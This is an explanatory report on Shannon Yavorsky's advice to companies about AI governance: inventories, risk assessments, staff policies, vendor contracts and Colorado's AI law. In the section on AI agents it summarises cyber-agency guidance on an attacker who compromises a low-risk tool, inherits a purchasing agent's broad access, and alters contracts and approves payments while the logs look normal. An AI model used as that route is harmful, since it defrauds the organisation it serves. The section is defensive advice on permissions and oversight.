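# Shannon Yavorsky's advice to companies on building AI governance programs

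## Who is Shannon Yavorsky, and what is an AI governance program?

Shannon Yavorsky is a lawyer who advises companies on data privacy, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. She is a partner at Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe, an international law firm, where she co-leads the AI practice and the Cyber, Privacy & Data Innovation group. Since late 2023 she has regularly spoken and written about how companies should govern the AI they build or use. She advises them to set up an AI governance program, meaning the roles, records, policies and checks a company uses to control its AI.

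Shannon Yavorsky's Orrick biography, *Shannon Yavorsky*, places her in San Francisco and London and lists her as qualified in California and in England and Wales. An older profile, IAPP's *Shannon Yavorsky*, also lists Ireland. The IAPP, or International Association of Privacy Professionals, trains and certifies privacy workers. These qualifications suit her clients, many of whom operate in both the US and Europe. They come from life sciences, health technology, finance, insurance, private equity, social media and technology.

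Orrick doesn't name most of these clients but describes some of the work. Yavorsky advised a medical device maker on diabetes products, including a monitor sold directly to consumers. Her advice covered US health-privacy law, an AI compliance program and the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. She also developed policies on AI governance and responsible use for what Orrick describes as the largest US network of independent primary care.

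### What a program consists of

Orrick's *AI Governance* (2025), a set of short answers for clients, defines AI governance as any policies, processes and practices an organization adopts to guide how it develops and uses AI. These range from ethical standards and data management to staff training.

An AI governance program has several parts. An AI inventory, which Yavorsky also calls an AI map, is a record of the company's AI systems, their uses, data and purposes. An AI risk assessment is a documented review of what could go wrong with a particular tool in a particular use, and what would reduce the risk. An acceptable use policy sets out which AI tools staff may use, for what, and with what data. Vendor contracts extend the company's control to AI it buys. Orrick's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends that a committee with legal, technical and business members run the program.

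Orrick's *Legal Considerations for AI Adoption* (2025) gives two examples of problems that an AI governance program is meant to prevent. In one, a company uses AI to generate code for its product, and copyright can't protect the result. In the other, a company runs sensitive client data through a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, without an enterprise license agreement. The first problem involves copyright and the second involves confidentiality and contract, so a company can need some form of AI governance even where no AI statute applies to it.

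Orrick advises that an AI governance strategy may be a legal requirement for organizations subject to the EU AI Act and other targeted laws. For other organizations it is a voluntary precaution, although Orrick calls it "critical for any organization engaging with AI technologies". That seems too strong if it means every organization needs a full program. A small firm whose staff use a chatbot to tidy their emails has much less to control than a hospital does, and Yavorsky tells companies to fit the effort to the risk.

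### Developer and deployer

Laws on AI often give different duties to the company that makes a system and the company that uses it. If a software firm builds a tool that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain buys it to help decide whom to interview, the firm is the developer and the chain is the deployer. EU law calls the developer a provider. The chain can also become a developer if it substantially modifies the tool.

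Yavorsky used the two terms in *Inside the EU AI Act*, a July 2025 episode of Orrick's RegFi podcast, when she described Colorado's 2024 AI Act. That law, which the state repealed in 2026, put duties on both kinds of company. Julia Apostle, an Orrick partner in Paris, explained on the same episode that the EU act puts most duties on providers and rather few on users. But she said that a company that builds an application on top of a large general-purpose model counts as a "downstream provider", even if the application is only for internal use. So the supermarket chain might take on a new legal role by building a screening tool in-house.

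Most companies are both developers and deployers to some extent, as Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, said in DataGrail's *Staying Ahead of AI and Global Privacy Regulations*, an autumn 2025 panel on which Yavorsky also spoke. The two labels therefore don't describe whole companies well, and a company has to ask which role it plays for each system.

### From privacy programs to AI programs

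Yavorsky came to AI from privacy law. The talks IAPP lists under her name run from December 2018 to April 2023, and all concern privacy or cybersecurity. One from 2019 is titled *Leveraging GDPR to Comply With CCPA*, after the EU's general data protection law and California's consumer privacy act. In her AI advice, she returns to the approach the title suggests, reusing the work done for one law when the next one arrives.

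On the DataGrail panel, Yavorsky said her team had taken many of the same companies through the GDPR and then the US state privacy laws, and was now going through "a similar exercise" to build AI compliance programs. On the RegFi episode, she said Orrick recommends building AI programs around core principles, as it did with privacy programs, and then adding the requirements of particular jurisdictions.

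Some privacy tools carry over to AI governance almost unchanged. Privacy teams keep data maps, which show what personal data a company holds, where it comes from and where it goes. The AI map does the same for AI systems. Privacy teams also write privacy impact assessments, which set out the risks of a planned use of personal data and ways to reduce them. Yavorsky spoke about these assessments at an IAPP meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, and the AI risk assessment she now recommends has much the same structure. On the DataGrail panel, she adapted the privacy profession's slogan "privacy by design" to "AI by design".

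Mapping is harder for AI than it was for the GDPR, though. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, who leads global privacy work at the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organization, agreed on the panel that mapping comes first, but pointed out that companies now struggle to know what to count. Under the GDPR they counted personal data, whereas with AI they have to work out which of their products and internal tools amount to an "AI system" or an automated process under several laws at once.

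The bigger difference from privacy work is in the risks. Yavorsky told the panel to look for intellectual property problems, bias and discrimination, and false output, which engineers call hallucination. A privacy review can miss all of these. When a programmer asks an AI tool for a block of code, neither the request nor the output may contain personal data, so a privacy reviewer has little to object to. The code may still be wrong, and the company may not own it in any useful sense. The supermarket chain could store every application lawfully and securely while the ranking tool scores women lower than men with the same experience. Tene said accuracy in particular was "not a privacy issue", though he thought it fundamental to whether the technology has a future.

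Exemptions from privacy laws don't reliably carry over to AI laws either. Jerry Buckley, who co-hosts RegFi, said that most US privacy laws exempt institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial firms, or by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Neither statute covers AI as such, so a bank that has been able to ignore state privacy laws has to pay closer attention to state AI laws. Yavorsky agreed and added that some states were narrowing the privacy exemption to cover only certain data rather than the whole institution.

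The two fields conflict in one respect. Under privacy law, companies should collect and expose as little personal data as they can, but AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, work better the more data they can reach. In *Making AI work for privacy*, Yavorsky, Barber and Carlson (2026) described this conflict to an audience of privacy professionals. They suggested mapping the datasets an agent will touch, then starting it with read-only access and widening its permissions as confidence grows. Privacy lawyers already map data, but here the map also sets the limits of what a piece of software may do.

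Privacy and AI governance overlap. Yavorsky noted on RegFi that many of the 19 US state privacy laws at the time also covered automated decision-making, and she called them a sort of proxy for AI regulation. A company with a working privacy program has therefore already dealt with some of what is now called AI law. Its main gap is people who can judge the other risks, such as employment lawyers for bias and engineers for accuracy.

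### The public record, 2023 to 2026

The earliest AI item is Orrick's *Stanford AI Symposium* (2023), an advance notice of an event on 13 November 2023 where Yavorsky was to co-lead a session called "Regulatory Update". The announced topics were AI governance in different jurisdictions and the legal, operational and reputational risks of using AI.

Yavorsky and her colleagues Annette Hurst and Daniel Healow wrote Orrick's *Generative AI Growth Demands New and Updated Company Policies* (2024), published on 25 January. It introduced the Gen AI Policy Builder, a tool that drafts an internal policy from a company's answers to a few questions. That August, Yavorsky co-led a panel at the summit of DataGrail, which sells software for running privacy programs. According to Orrick's *Data Grail Summit* (2024), her fellow panelists were Keith Enright, Google's chief privacy officer, and Stacey Schesser,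 a deputy attorney general of California.

More of the sources date from 2025. On 16 January, Orrick announced her blog post for The L Suite, a community for in-house lawyers, which drew on a webinar with Laura Belmont, general counsel of Civis Analytics. The RegFi episode followed in July, and then the DataGrail panel. DataGrail's page for the panel is undated, but Tene mentions that California's governor had signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, "last week". The signing was on 29 September 2025, according to JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles, which puts the panel in early October.

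A webinar with Priya Keshav, founder of the consultancy Meru Data, also seems to date from 2025. Meru Data's *Strategies for AI Governance* presents it as a discussion of how governance frameworks reduce operational and legal risk and maintain public trust. The IAPP approved the webinar for continuing-education credit, but that does not make it an IAPP talk.

She did give one of those on AI, a web conference on 24 March 2026 with Daniel Barber, DataGrail's chief executive, and Christopher Carlson, privacy officer at the healthcare company Aledade. IAPP's *Making AI work for privacy* (2026) documents it. According to a timeline in the slides, companies had to write rules for general use of AI in 2024, for narrower matters such as meeting transcription and HR tools in 2025, and for agents from 2026 on.

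Agents were also the subject of a workshop that Orrick co-hosted in its Menlo Park office on 21 October 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF AI Governance Workshop* (2026) lists Yavorsky as a speaker, along with staff from Microsoft, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Cisco and General Motors. The program included two exercises. The first was on what a user has authorized an agent to do and how a company could prove it, and the second was on what data an agent should share when it hands work to another organization's agent. Eight days later, Software Engineering Daily, a podcast for programmers, released an interview with Yavorsky titled *AI Regulation and What Every Tech Company Should Know* (2026). It covers state AI laws, governance and shadow AI, which is AI tools that staff use without the company's knowledge or approval.

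Besides giving talks, Yavorsky regularly publishes client updates. JD Supra lists about two dozen under her name up to December 2025. They cover subjects well beyond AI, including facial recognition in stadiums, genetic data, and fines against retailers under California's privacy law.

### How far the record shows her own views

The RegFi episode is the best evidence of what Yavorsky thinks because its transcript names every speaker. The DataGrail transcript has more practical advice, but it is machine-generated and has no speaker labels. It also contains errors, such as "adversary" for "anniversary" and "Dvorsky" for "Yavorsky", so its exact wording is less reliable than its substance. Readers can tell who is answering in most places because the moderator usually calls on people by name, and the remarks attributed to Yavorsky from this transcript all follow such a prompt.

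The other sources are harder to attribute to Yavorsky individually. The Policy Builder article has three authors and the March 2026 slides have three presenters, and neither shows who contributed what. Orrick's two Q&As name no author, so they are direct evidence only of the firm's position. They are indirect evidence of Yavorsky's own views, since she helps set that position as co-head of the practice. The notices for Stanford and the 2024 summit give little beyond where she spoke and on what subject.

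Law firms publish guidance partly to attract clients, and some of this material is openly promotional. The January 2024 article lists five risks of generative AI and explains after each one how Orrick's own tool can reduce it. The slides that Yavorsky and colleagues presented in 2026 mention, in a survey of current lawsuits, that Orrick is defending Microsoft and Workday. DataGrail, which hosted two of her panels and sponsored the web conference, also has a commercial interest. Its software helps companies map their data, which is the first step she recommends.

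None of this makes the advice wrong, and Zanfir-Fortuna, who doesn't work for a law firm, also put mapping first. But the incentives favor telling companies that they need more governance and more outside help, and the questioners were colleagues, sponsors or friends. Nobody on the DataGrail panel or the RegFi episode pressed Yavorsky on what a program costs or how a company would know that its program had worked.

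## How does a company list its AI, judge the risks and assign responsibility?

Yavorsky advises companies to start by finding out what AI they already use. On Orrick's RegFi podcast, she said her first tip would be to talk to stakeholders across the organization, since many companies "don't really have their arms around" the AI they use. The company can then assess the risks of particular uses and decide who is responsible for them.

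### The inventory

The most specific advice on what to record in an AI inventory comes from an Orrick panel in autumn 2025, where Yavorsky presented the US perspective. The panel advised companies to document every AI system's uses, data sources and purposes, and to classify each system by regulatory risk level (Orrick, *Navigating Global AI Compliance*, 2025). The supermarket chain would record that it uses its ranking tool to score applicants for store jobs, that the purpose is faster hiring, and that the data come from application forms and perhaps from records of past hires. If the chain uses the tool in Europe, it would classify the risk as high, because the EU AI Act puts recruitment tools in its high-risk category.

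Classifying its AI systems can reduce a company's work. Julia Apostle said on RegFi that the vast majority of AI systems carry very few obligations under the EU act, and that a company may only have to tell people they are interacting with AI. Lowenstein Sandler (2026), another US law firm, recommends a longer inventory entry that also covers architecture, data flows and stakeholders. Recording data flows seems worth the extra work, because a tool that looks self-contained may send what staff type to another company's model.

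Yavorsky told the DataGrail panel that an inventory "sounds simple" but has proved quite difficult, partly because of shadow AI, which she called "shadow IT". Companies were discovering a "secret faction" of staff who used a range of AI tools. She starts with conversations with stakeholders, but these will miss some of this use because people have a reason not to mention tools they weren't supposed to use. *Auditing and Governing Shadow AI*, a guide from the consultancy Eliassen Group, adds purchase records, vendor contracts and web logs to the interviews. These records won't show a free chatbot on an employee's own phone.

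Vendors cause the other difficulty by adding AI to software the company already has. Yavorsky warned that someone can turn on such a feature "with the slide of a toggle". Legal and security teams usually review software when the company buys it, so they may have approved the product before it had any AI. Colin Levy of Malbek likewise writes in *Before Adopting AI, Implement an AI Governance Framework* (Today's General Counsel, 2026) that AI arrives in platform updates and contract renewals, so governance questions often come up after the technology is in place. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs advises companies to assume that a vendor's software may contain AI unless they have ruled it out. A company could also limit who can turn on new features, so that turning one on prompts a new entry in its list of AI.

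Few companies seem to have a full list of the AI they use. Larridin surveyed over 350 senior leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees for its 2026 report, and 38% said they had a comprehensive inventory of the AI applications in use. In Transcend's *We asked privacy leaders about AI at the IAPP Global Summit* (2026), fewer than one in five had a complete, actively maintained inventory of AI systems with access to customer data. Transcend ran that poll at its own conference booth and gave no sample size, so Larridin's figure deserves more weight. Both firms sell products to companies with this problem, so they have a reason to find a large gap. But some of the 38% probably have incomplete lists without knowing it, because their companies use AI tools they haven't found.

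Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports more directly on unapproved use, based on a survey of 750 respondents across the Americas, Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The share who didn't know whether employees were using unapproved generative AI rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. Companies may have become less able to see what employees use, or companies that used to feel sure may have realized they had no way of knowing.

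Unapproved tools also turn up in security incidents. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) presents a study of 602 organizations that had suffered data breaches. Cybersecurity Dive reports from it that 43% of security incidents involved shadow AI, more than double the share a year earlier. Because the study covered only organizations with breaches, the figure doesn't show how common shadow AI is elsewhere, and a tool can be involved in an incident without causing it. The study's most relevant finding for Yavorsky's advice is that only 38% of these organizations required IT approval before anyone deployed AI, down from 45% in 2025, according to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. Fewer organizations can therefore add AI tools to an inventory when they approve them, which is the easiest time to do it.

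### The risk assessment

Yavorsky said on the DataGrail panel that an assessment may not be necessary in all circumstances, and that a company should first work out its "gates" or "triggers" for one. She called assessments "a great hygiene practice".

She didn't list any triggers, but Omer Tene gave some on the same panel. He sorts uses into red, yellow and green. Red uses, such as college admissions decisions or a chatbot for children, need a lawyer and a full assessment. Yellow uses might require staff to follow a policy or do some risk analysis first. Staff can go ahead with green uses, such as making a presentation without personal data or copyright problems. Tene wanted a green category because a general counsel can't field a thousand questions a day about ChatGPT. He said he was still working out what the categories should be.

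Assessments can also differ in scope. Micaela McMurrough of Covington (2025) describes a broad assessment that guides the whole enterprise. Particular uses may need their own assessments within it. For example, a hospital group might decide once that no AI tool may store patient data abroad, and then separately assess a tool that reads scans.

Once a trigger applies, the company starts Yavorsky's assessment by naming the tool and its proposed use, then lists the risks, such as intellectual property problems, bias or false output. Next it asks "whether and how that matters" in the setting, and builds in mitigation for the risks that do. She said a risk may matter less outside a high-risk area, and more in healthcare or financial services or where the tool handles sensitive personal information.

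This third step, which she called calibration, requires the most judgment, but she gave no scale for it. Mayer Brown's *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) offers a more formal version in which companies assess how likely each harm is and how severe it would be, then match the mitigation to the score. Assessing likelihood and severity separately helps because a language model may invent facts equally often in two departments, with far worse consequences in one than in the other.

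Yavorsky used "AI by design" to mean building in mitigation. The phrase is based on "privacy by design", the principle that companies should put protections into a product while designing it, when changes are still cheap. For AI, this means assessing the tool before launch and using the results to change its settings, its access to data or the human checks around it. Yavorsky made the comparison in passing and didn't develop it into a method. The idea needs some adapting for bought software, where the company can't control how the model works but can still design how its staff use it.

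Most companies don't seem to have reached this stage. *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, reports that 30% of the more than 850 business leaders it surveyed in eight countries in 2025 had a process for assessing AI risks. Thomson Reuters reports that a study of nearly 3,000 companies by its foundation and UNESCO found that 72% conducted no AI impact assessments. But that study relied on public information, so it may have missed assessments that companies didn't publish. BSI's figure is the better guide to what happens internally, although BSI sells training and tools for AI governance.

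### The same feature in a clinic and a marketing team

Yavorsky's public advice doesn't include a worked case, so this example is invented. A clinic holds video appointments on ordinary meeting software. In a routine update, the vendor adds an AI feature that transcribes and summarizes each call. A marketing team at another company gets the same update.

| | Clinic | Marketing team |
|---|---|---|
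| System | Meeting software with AI summaries | Meeting software with AI summaries |
| Use | Summarizing video appointments | Summarizing weekly planning meetings |
| Data source | Conversations between doctors and patients | Conversations between colleagues |
| Purpose | Less note-taking for doctors | A record of who agreed to do what |
| Regulatory risk level | Unsettled until a lawyer has checked health-privacy and recording laws | Low, if everyone present agrees to the recording |
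| Trigger | A new AI feature will handle health data | None, after a quick check |
| Decision | Off, except in a small supervised trial | On, for internal meetings only |

At the clinic, the most serious risk is false output, while intellectual property hardly matters. If a patient says she takes 15 milligrams of a drug and the summary lists 50, another doctor may later rely on the wrong dose. The transcription may also work less well for patients with strong accents, which would make its errors a discrimination problem as well as an accuracy problem. The recording is also a risk. Tene pointed out that AI transcription can fall under state wiretapping laws that require the other party's consent, and that it creates records a company may have to hand over in a lawsuit.

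The clinic therefore keeps the feature off except in a trial with two doctors. Before the trial, it checks that its contract with the vendor covers patient data. The doctors ask each patient for permission and correct every summary before it enters the medical record. After a month, the clinic compares a sample of the summaries with the recordings. If it finds that the doctors missed mistakes about medicines, it ends the trial, because their review was supposed to make the feature safe and hasn't worked.

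The marketing team would use the same software, perhaps with the same error rate. But if the summary gives the wrong deadline, somebody who was at the meeting will probably notice, and the harm is small if nobody does. The team can turn the feature on after telling everyone about it. It should reassess the risk before using the feature on calls with clients, who may not have agreed to a recording and may discuss confidential plans. Ward and Smith's *Creating Harmony* similarly rates résumé screening and loan applications as high risk and external marketing copy as moderate.

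A company with both departments would need two inventory entries for this one product. A list of software names wouldn't show the difference in use that determines the outcome, so the inventory has to list each use separately. That makes it much longer, which is another reason to approve low-risk uses quickly.

### Who should lead

The October 2025 panel said technology teams should lead AI governance, with legal and compliance providing "support, not leadership". It recommended a steering committee that includes legal, IT, product, HR and procurement. It also advised companies to write down who is responsible for what, because AI laws, unlike privacy law, don't define specific officer roles, and the panel expected European regulators to ask for written evidence. Orrick's summary presents this as the advice of the whole panel, which also included Christian Schröder and Matthew Coleman of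 Orrick and Avishay Klein of the law firm Barnea, so it can't be credited to Yavorsky alone.

Surprisingly, the panel of lawyers would put engineers in charge, and the summary doesn't explain why. But the choice makes practical sense, because technology staff can see which tools connect to the company's systems and they control the settings. If a lawyer decides that the clinic's summaries must stay off, someone in IT has to turn them off and notice if an update turns them back on.

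Schellman, an audit firm, argues against leaving too much to IT in *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026). It surveyed 525 US professionals involved in evaluating, deploying, securing or governing AI (O'Bannon, *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*, 2026) and found that 42% of organizations leave decisions on buying and adopting AI to the chief information officer or head of IT. In most of these organizations, the same person is accountable if the tool causes harm. Schellman argues that these executives have an incentive to judge their own purchases low-risk, and that nobody else is in a position to challenge them.

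Schellman still wants one executive to hold ultimate accountability, and accepts that this could be the chief information officer, but it doesn't want that person to decide alone. Legal, security, compliance, procurement and the business units that use the tools should all contribute to the decision. This is close to the panel's steering committee, and the two positions are compatible as long as the committee can say no. The word "support" leaves it unclear whether it can. A reasonable reading is that technology teams should run the inventory and the controls, while someone other than the person who wants a tool approves its assessment. At the clinic, IT could manage the trial and a senior doctor could have the power to stop it.

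An IAPP survey of 671 respondents offers some support for a different leader. Where the privacy function had primary responsibility for AI governance, 67% of respondents were confident that they could comply with the EU AI Act, a significantly higher share than among the others. But confidence is a poor measure of compliance. O'Bannon reports that 74% of organizations in Schellman's survey thought they were ready for an audit and only 27% were. Privacy teams may also be more confident simply because they know European regulation better.

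BSI reviewed the ways companies assign responsibility for AI and found little evidence that any of them consistently works better than the others or is best at preventing failures. Companies mostly seem to give the job to whoever already has authority. The panel's advice is therefore a sensible default with no proven advantage. A firm of twenty people doesn't need a five-department committee to follow it and could instead name one person who knows when to call a lawyer.

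### Inventories and AI agents

AI agents make the inventory harder to rely on. A summary tool produces text that someone can read and correct, whereas an agent can act on its own output. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with five other cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes agents with their own permissions and access to tools. Some can also create "sub-agents" to carry out parts of a task, so the number of agents can change after the company completes the inventory.

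The agencies give an example of why a list of tools isn't enough. An organization sets up an agent to handle purchasing approvals, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

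An inventory that correctly listed both the agent and the minor tool could still have missed this danger, because it came from the connection between them. A useful entry for an agent would therefore also list the systems the agent can read or change, the other tools and agents it depends on, and when someone last reviewed its permissions. The guidance warns against relying on permissions that the system checks only at startup, since an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

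Other guidance from 2026 adds controls on what an agent may do. In January, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced what it called the world's first comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). As Mondaq summarizes it, each agent should have a unique identity tied to a supervising agent or user, and access only to the tools and data it needs. Mayer Brown recommends that companies require human approval before an agent does anything irreversible or outside its assigned work, keep logs, and be able to stop the agent in real time. The firm also warns of alert fatigue, in which people who have to approve too many actions stop reading the requests.

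In *The Acceleration Problem*, a set of slides for privacy professionals, Christel Durand argues that programs built on inventories, assessments and reviews assume people can observe and act on data in time, and that this assumption is failing. She wants measurable controls in the systems themselves. Those controls also depend on an inventory, since a company can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about. Her criticism applies mainly to companies that do only the paperwork.

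In a survey of 235 security leaders at large enterprises, 71% said their organizations used AI tools that reach core business systems such as Salesforce and SAP, but only 16% said they governed that access effectively (Çıtak, 2026). Saviynt, one of the survey's two publishers, sells software for controlling such access. Not all of the tools counted in the 71% are agents.

The advice also differs on how much agents should be allowed to do. Yavorsky and her co-presenters suggested starting with read-only access, which leaves room for wider access later, whereas the six agencies tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. If the clinic's vendor next offered an agent that updates medical records after each appointment, Yavorsky's approach would allow a cautious trial in which the agent could read the records but not change them. Under the agencies' advice, the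 clinic might let an agent book meeting rooms but would keep it out of patient records.

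## What rules should a company set for its staff and its AI vendors?

Once a company knows which AI it uses and how risky each use is, it has to tell its staff how they may use it and agree terms with the vendors that supply it. Yavorsky has published much more about the rules for staff than about vendor terms.

### The Gen AI Policy Builder

Companies that use the Gen AI Policy Builder state how they use generative AI and how much risk they will accept, according to Orrick's January 2024 article on the tool. They receive a draft policy written by people rather than AI. Yavorsky still advises clients on policies with the tool, according to her Orrick biography. The policies cover both employees and contractors, and they also cover AI that isn't generative.

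The first of the article's five risks is that employees trust output they haven't checked, and the company acts on or publishes false information. To control this risk, the article proposes a list of acceptable and prohibited uses. The list rules out AI for some tasks but doesn't make anyone check its output for the rest, so a policy also needs to name who does the checking. Orrick's *8 Intellectual Property and Commercial Questions to Ask Your Generative AI Tool* (2023) had already advised companies to keep a person involved, especially when content goes outside the company.

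The second risk is that staff will use AI without the company's knowledge or approval. The Policy Builder addresses this with a standard approval process. Staff can open a free chatbot in seconds, so they will probably ignore a process that takes weeks.

The third risk is that confidential data leaks, for example when a programmer pastes source code into a chatbot. The company could lose trade secret protection, which covers only information that its owner takes steps to keep secret. It could also break a contract with a client or a privacy law. The Policy Builder suggests additions to the company's existing confidentiality rules. Under the simpler default in Orrick's *AI Use* (2025), staff shouldn't enter confidential, proprietary or personal data without express authorization, and they should have a clear contact for questions.

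The fourth risk is treating all uses alike, and the control is to sort them.

The fifth is existing law, which can apply to AI without mentioning it. The slides that Yavorsky and her co-presenters used for the IAPP in March 2026 include two cases. A Canadian court held Air Canada responsible for wrong fare information that its chatbot gave a passenger. In Massachusetts, the lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations that it broke consumer protection and fair lending laws, partly through its use of AI models.

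The Policy Builder addresses this risk with a draft that takes account of current regulatory guidance, including guidance that isn't yet binding. That helps at first, but a policy from January 2024 would probably have no rules for AI agents. The 2026 slides recommend a specific policy on what agents may access.

### Sorting uses by risk

According to the article, a company can let staff draft internal training documents with AI without much change in its overall risk, but sending unverified output outside the company creates a new and material risk. The two cases differ in who reads the text and whether anyone has checked it, so a policy can allow AI for a press release if someone who knows the facts approves the final version.

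The audience for an AI tool's output alone is a poor guide to risk. The supermarket chain's applicant scores never leave the company, but they help decide who gets a job. The article recommends checks that match the nature and size of the risk, and gives the difference between internal and public-facing uses only as an example. A company that made this example its main rule would overlook the hiring tool's risk.

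Omer Tene sorts AI uses into red, yellow and green, looking first at what is at stake. His two red examples, college admissions and a children's chatbot, have very different audiences. He also told the DataGrail panel that the choice of tool can matter, and that a use might be green if staff use an enterprise version that protects the data going in and out.

The supermarket chain could combine the two approaches in an acceptable use policy like this invented one:

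| Use | Category | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a training guide for new cashiers | Green | Use an approved tool; the trainer reads the guide before handing it out |
| Summarizing customer complaints | Yellow | Use the enterprise tool only, and remove names first |
| Drafting a product recall notice | Yellow | The food safety manager checks every fact before publication |
| Scoring job applicants | Red | Ask the legal team, which requires a full risk assessment |

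Both approaches leave much to judgment. The Policy Builder relies on the company's own statement of how much risk it will accept, and a company in a hurry can raise that level. Tene gave no examples of yellow uses, although much everyday office work probably belongs there. Staff also have to recognize which category a task is in, which is one reason to train the whole organization in AI literacy, as Orrick's October 2025 panel advised.

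In Colorado, an acceptable use policy can also help determine whether *Senate Bill 26-189*, the 2026 law that replaced the state's AI Act, applies to a tool. The law doesn't cover tools that communicate with consumers in ordinary language to answer questions or generate content, as long as nobody markets, configures or intends them for use in consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using their content in those decisions.

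The law counts employees as consumers, so a general chatbot for staff may qualify. The law doesn't specify whether the policy has to be the vendor's or the company's own, so a careful company would put the ban in its own policy too. A written ban may not be enough if managers routinely paste in job applications and ask the chatbot whom to interview, because the company will then struggle to show that nobody intended that use.

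### Enterprise licenses and AI-generated code

Orrick's summary of Yavorsky's L Suite post describes two problems relevant to both staff rules and vendor contracts: confidential data put into a model without an enterprise license, and product code that copyright can't protect. A good contract can do a lot about the first problem but very little about the second.

Orrick explained in 2023 that vendors often offer much the same tool on free and enterprise terms. Some terms let the vendor train its models on whatever users type, and vendors can usually change their online terms. An enterprise agreement may cost more, but it can fix the terms for its duration and prohibit training on the customer's data.

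A consultant who pastes a client's unpublished sales figures into a free chatbot may break the consultancy's confidentiality agreement, even if nobody else ever sees the figures. An enterprise license might not prevent this, because the client's contract may forbid sharing the figures with any outside company. Orrick's 2023 article therefore advises companies to check whether they need to amend their customer contracts, or hold the AI vendor to the same confidentiality standard.

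The US Copyright Office doesn't register works that AI created alone, so a company may have no copyright claim if a competitor copies its AI-generated code. A vendor can agree that the customer owns the output, but their contract can't create a copyright. The office may register the parts of a work that a person wrote. Trade secret law can also protect code that the company keeps secret, but not code that anyone can read, such as a script that runs in a customer's web browser.

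Orrick advised companies to prohibit generative AI, or ensure that people contribute enough of their own expression, in any work they must be able to stop competitors from using. A complete ban would be costly for most software companies. They could limit the ban to the few parts of a product that competitors would most want to copy, and keep records of what their programmers wrote in the rest.

### What vendor contracts should settle

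Yavorsky and her colleagues advise companies to assess a vendor's AI before using it. Orrick's *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which she wrote with Nick Farnsworth, Matthew Coleman and Peter Graham, recommends that companies set up a process for assessing the risks of third-party AI and account for those risks in their contracting procedures. The October 2025 panel also advised companies to update contracts to address AI risks and responsibilities.

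Orrick's unsigned 2025 guidance lists more specific questions for vendors, including whether the vendor will train public models on the customer's data, which other companies can see the inputs, and how quickly those companies must report a breach. It also recommends asking for audit results, which are better evidence than sales claims. In 2024, Pieces Technologies settled with the Texas attorney general over allegations that it had made false and misleading statements about the accuracy and safety of its AI software for clinicians.

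In her articles and talks, Yavorsky tells companies to update their contracts but doesn't explain what the new clauses should provide. Her biography does mention negotiating agreements for AI features. Other lawyers have written in more detail about the terms.

Morgan Lewis' *Key Considerations When Allowing a Vendor to Train Its AI Models*, from June 2026, is mainly about training on customer data. Some vendors use a customer's data only to serve that customer, while others want to use it to improve models that all their customers use. If the supermarket chain agreed to the broader use, its past hiring data could help improve a tool that the vendor also sells to a rival. Morgan Lewis suggests that customers prohibit training, require their consent first, or limit training to certain data or to a model that only they use.

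Morgan Lewis points out that a vendor with broad training rights may indefinitely keep what its models learned, even if the contract says the customer owns the raw data. The contract should therefore state which rights survive when it ends and what the vendor must delete. The firm also recommends asking whether the vendor can retrain a model or purge what the model has learned. Since that may be difficult, keeping sensitive data out of training is safer.

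Contracts also need to cover changes to the model, because the vendor may replace the version a company assessed. From January 2027, Colorado's new law will require developers to notify deployers of updates likely to materially affect a tool's output or performance. But the duty covers only technology that materially influences consequential decisions, and developers need only give notice "within a reasonable time", which could be after the change. For other tools, a company has to negotiate its own right to notice. The clinic with the meeting software would want notice before the vendor adds an AI feature, and the right to keep the feature off.

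The last major term is liability, which companies often allocate through an indemnity, in which one party promises to cover certain losses of the other. A vendor of ordinary software can fairly easily promise that the software's output won't infringe anyone's intellectual property, because that output follows from the vendor's own code and data. According to an article in the National Law Review, AI output is less predictable and may draw on a broad range of data. In 2023, Orrick expected vendors to resist such promises, especially for free tools. It also advised customers to seek audit or information rights, since a company may need the vendor's help to answer a regulator's questions about a tool.

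### Colorado's limit on shifting liability

Even a customer with enough bargaining power to obtain a broad indemnity can't always rely on it. Colorado's new law voids contract terms that require one party to indemnify, defend or hold harmless a developer or deployer for its own acts or omissions in using automated technology to make consequential decisions that violate the state's anti-discrimination laws. The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

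Courts will divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000 over the supermarket chain's ranking tool, and the court attributes 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the chain. The developer then owes $60,000 and the chain owes $40,000, and neither can enforce a contract clause that shifts its share to the other.

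The rule doesn't stop a developer from relying on an indemnity if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer hadn't intended, marketed or contracted for, as long as the developer met its duties to document the tool and give notice of changes. For example, if the chain used the ranking tool to decide which existing staff to lay off, a clause protecting the developer could still be valid. The law also allows either company to buy insurance against these claims.

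Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the law voids clauses that indemnify a party against liability for its own discriminatory use, and advises companies to audit their vendor contracts for void terms. The statute does not affect indemnities for matters such as copyright claims or data breaches. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, which lists Tene among its contacts, describes the law too broadly, as voiding indemnification clauses in general.

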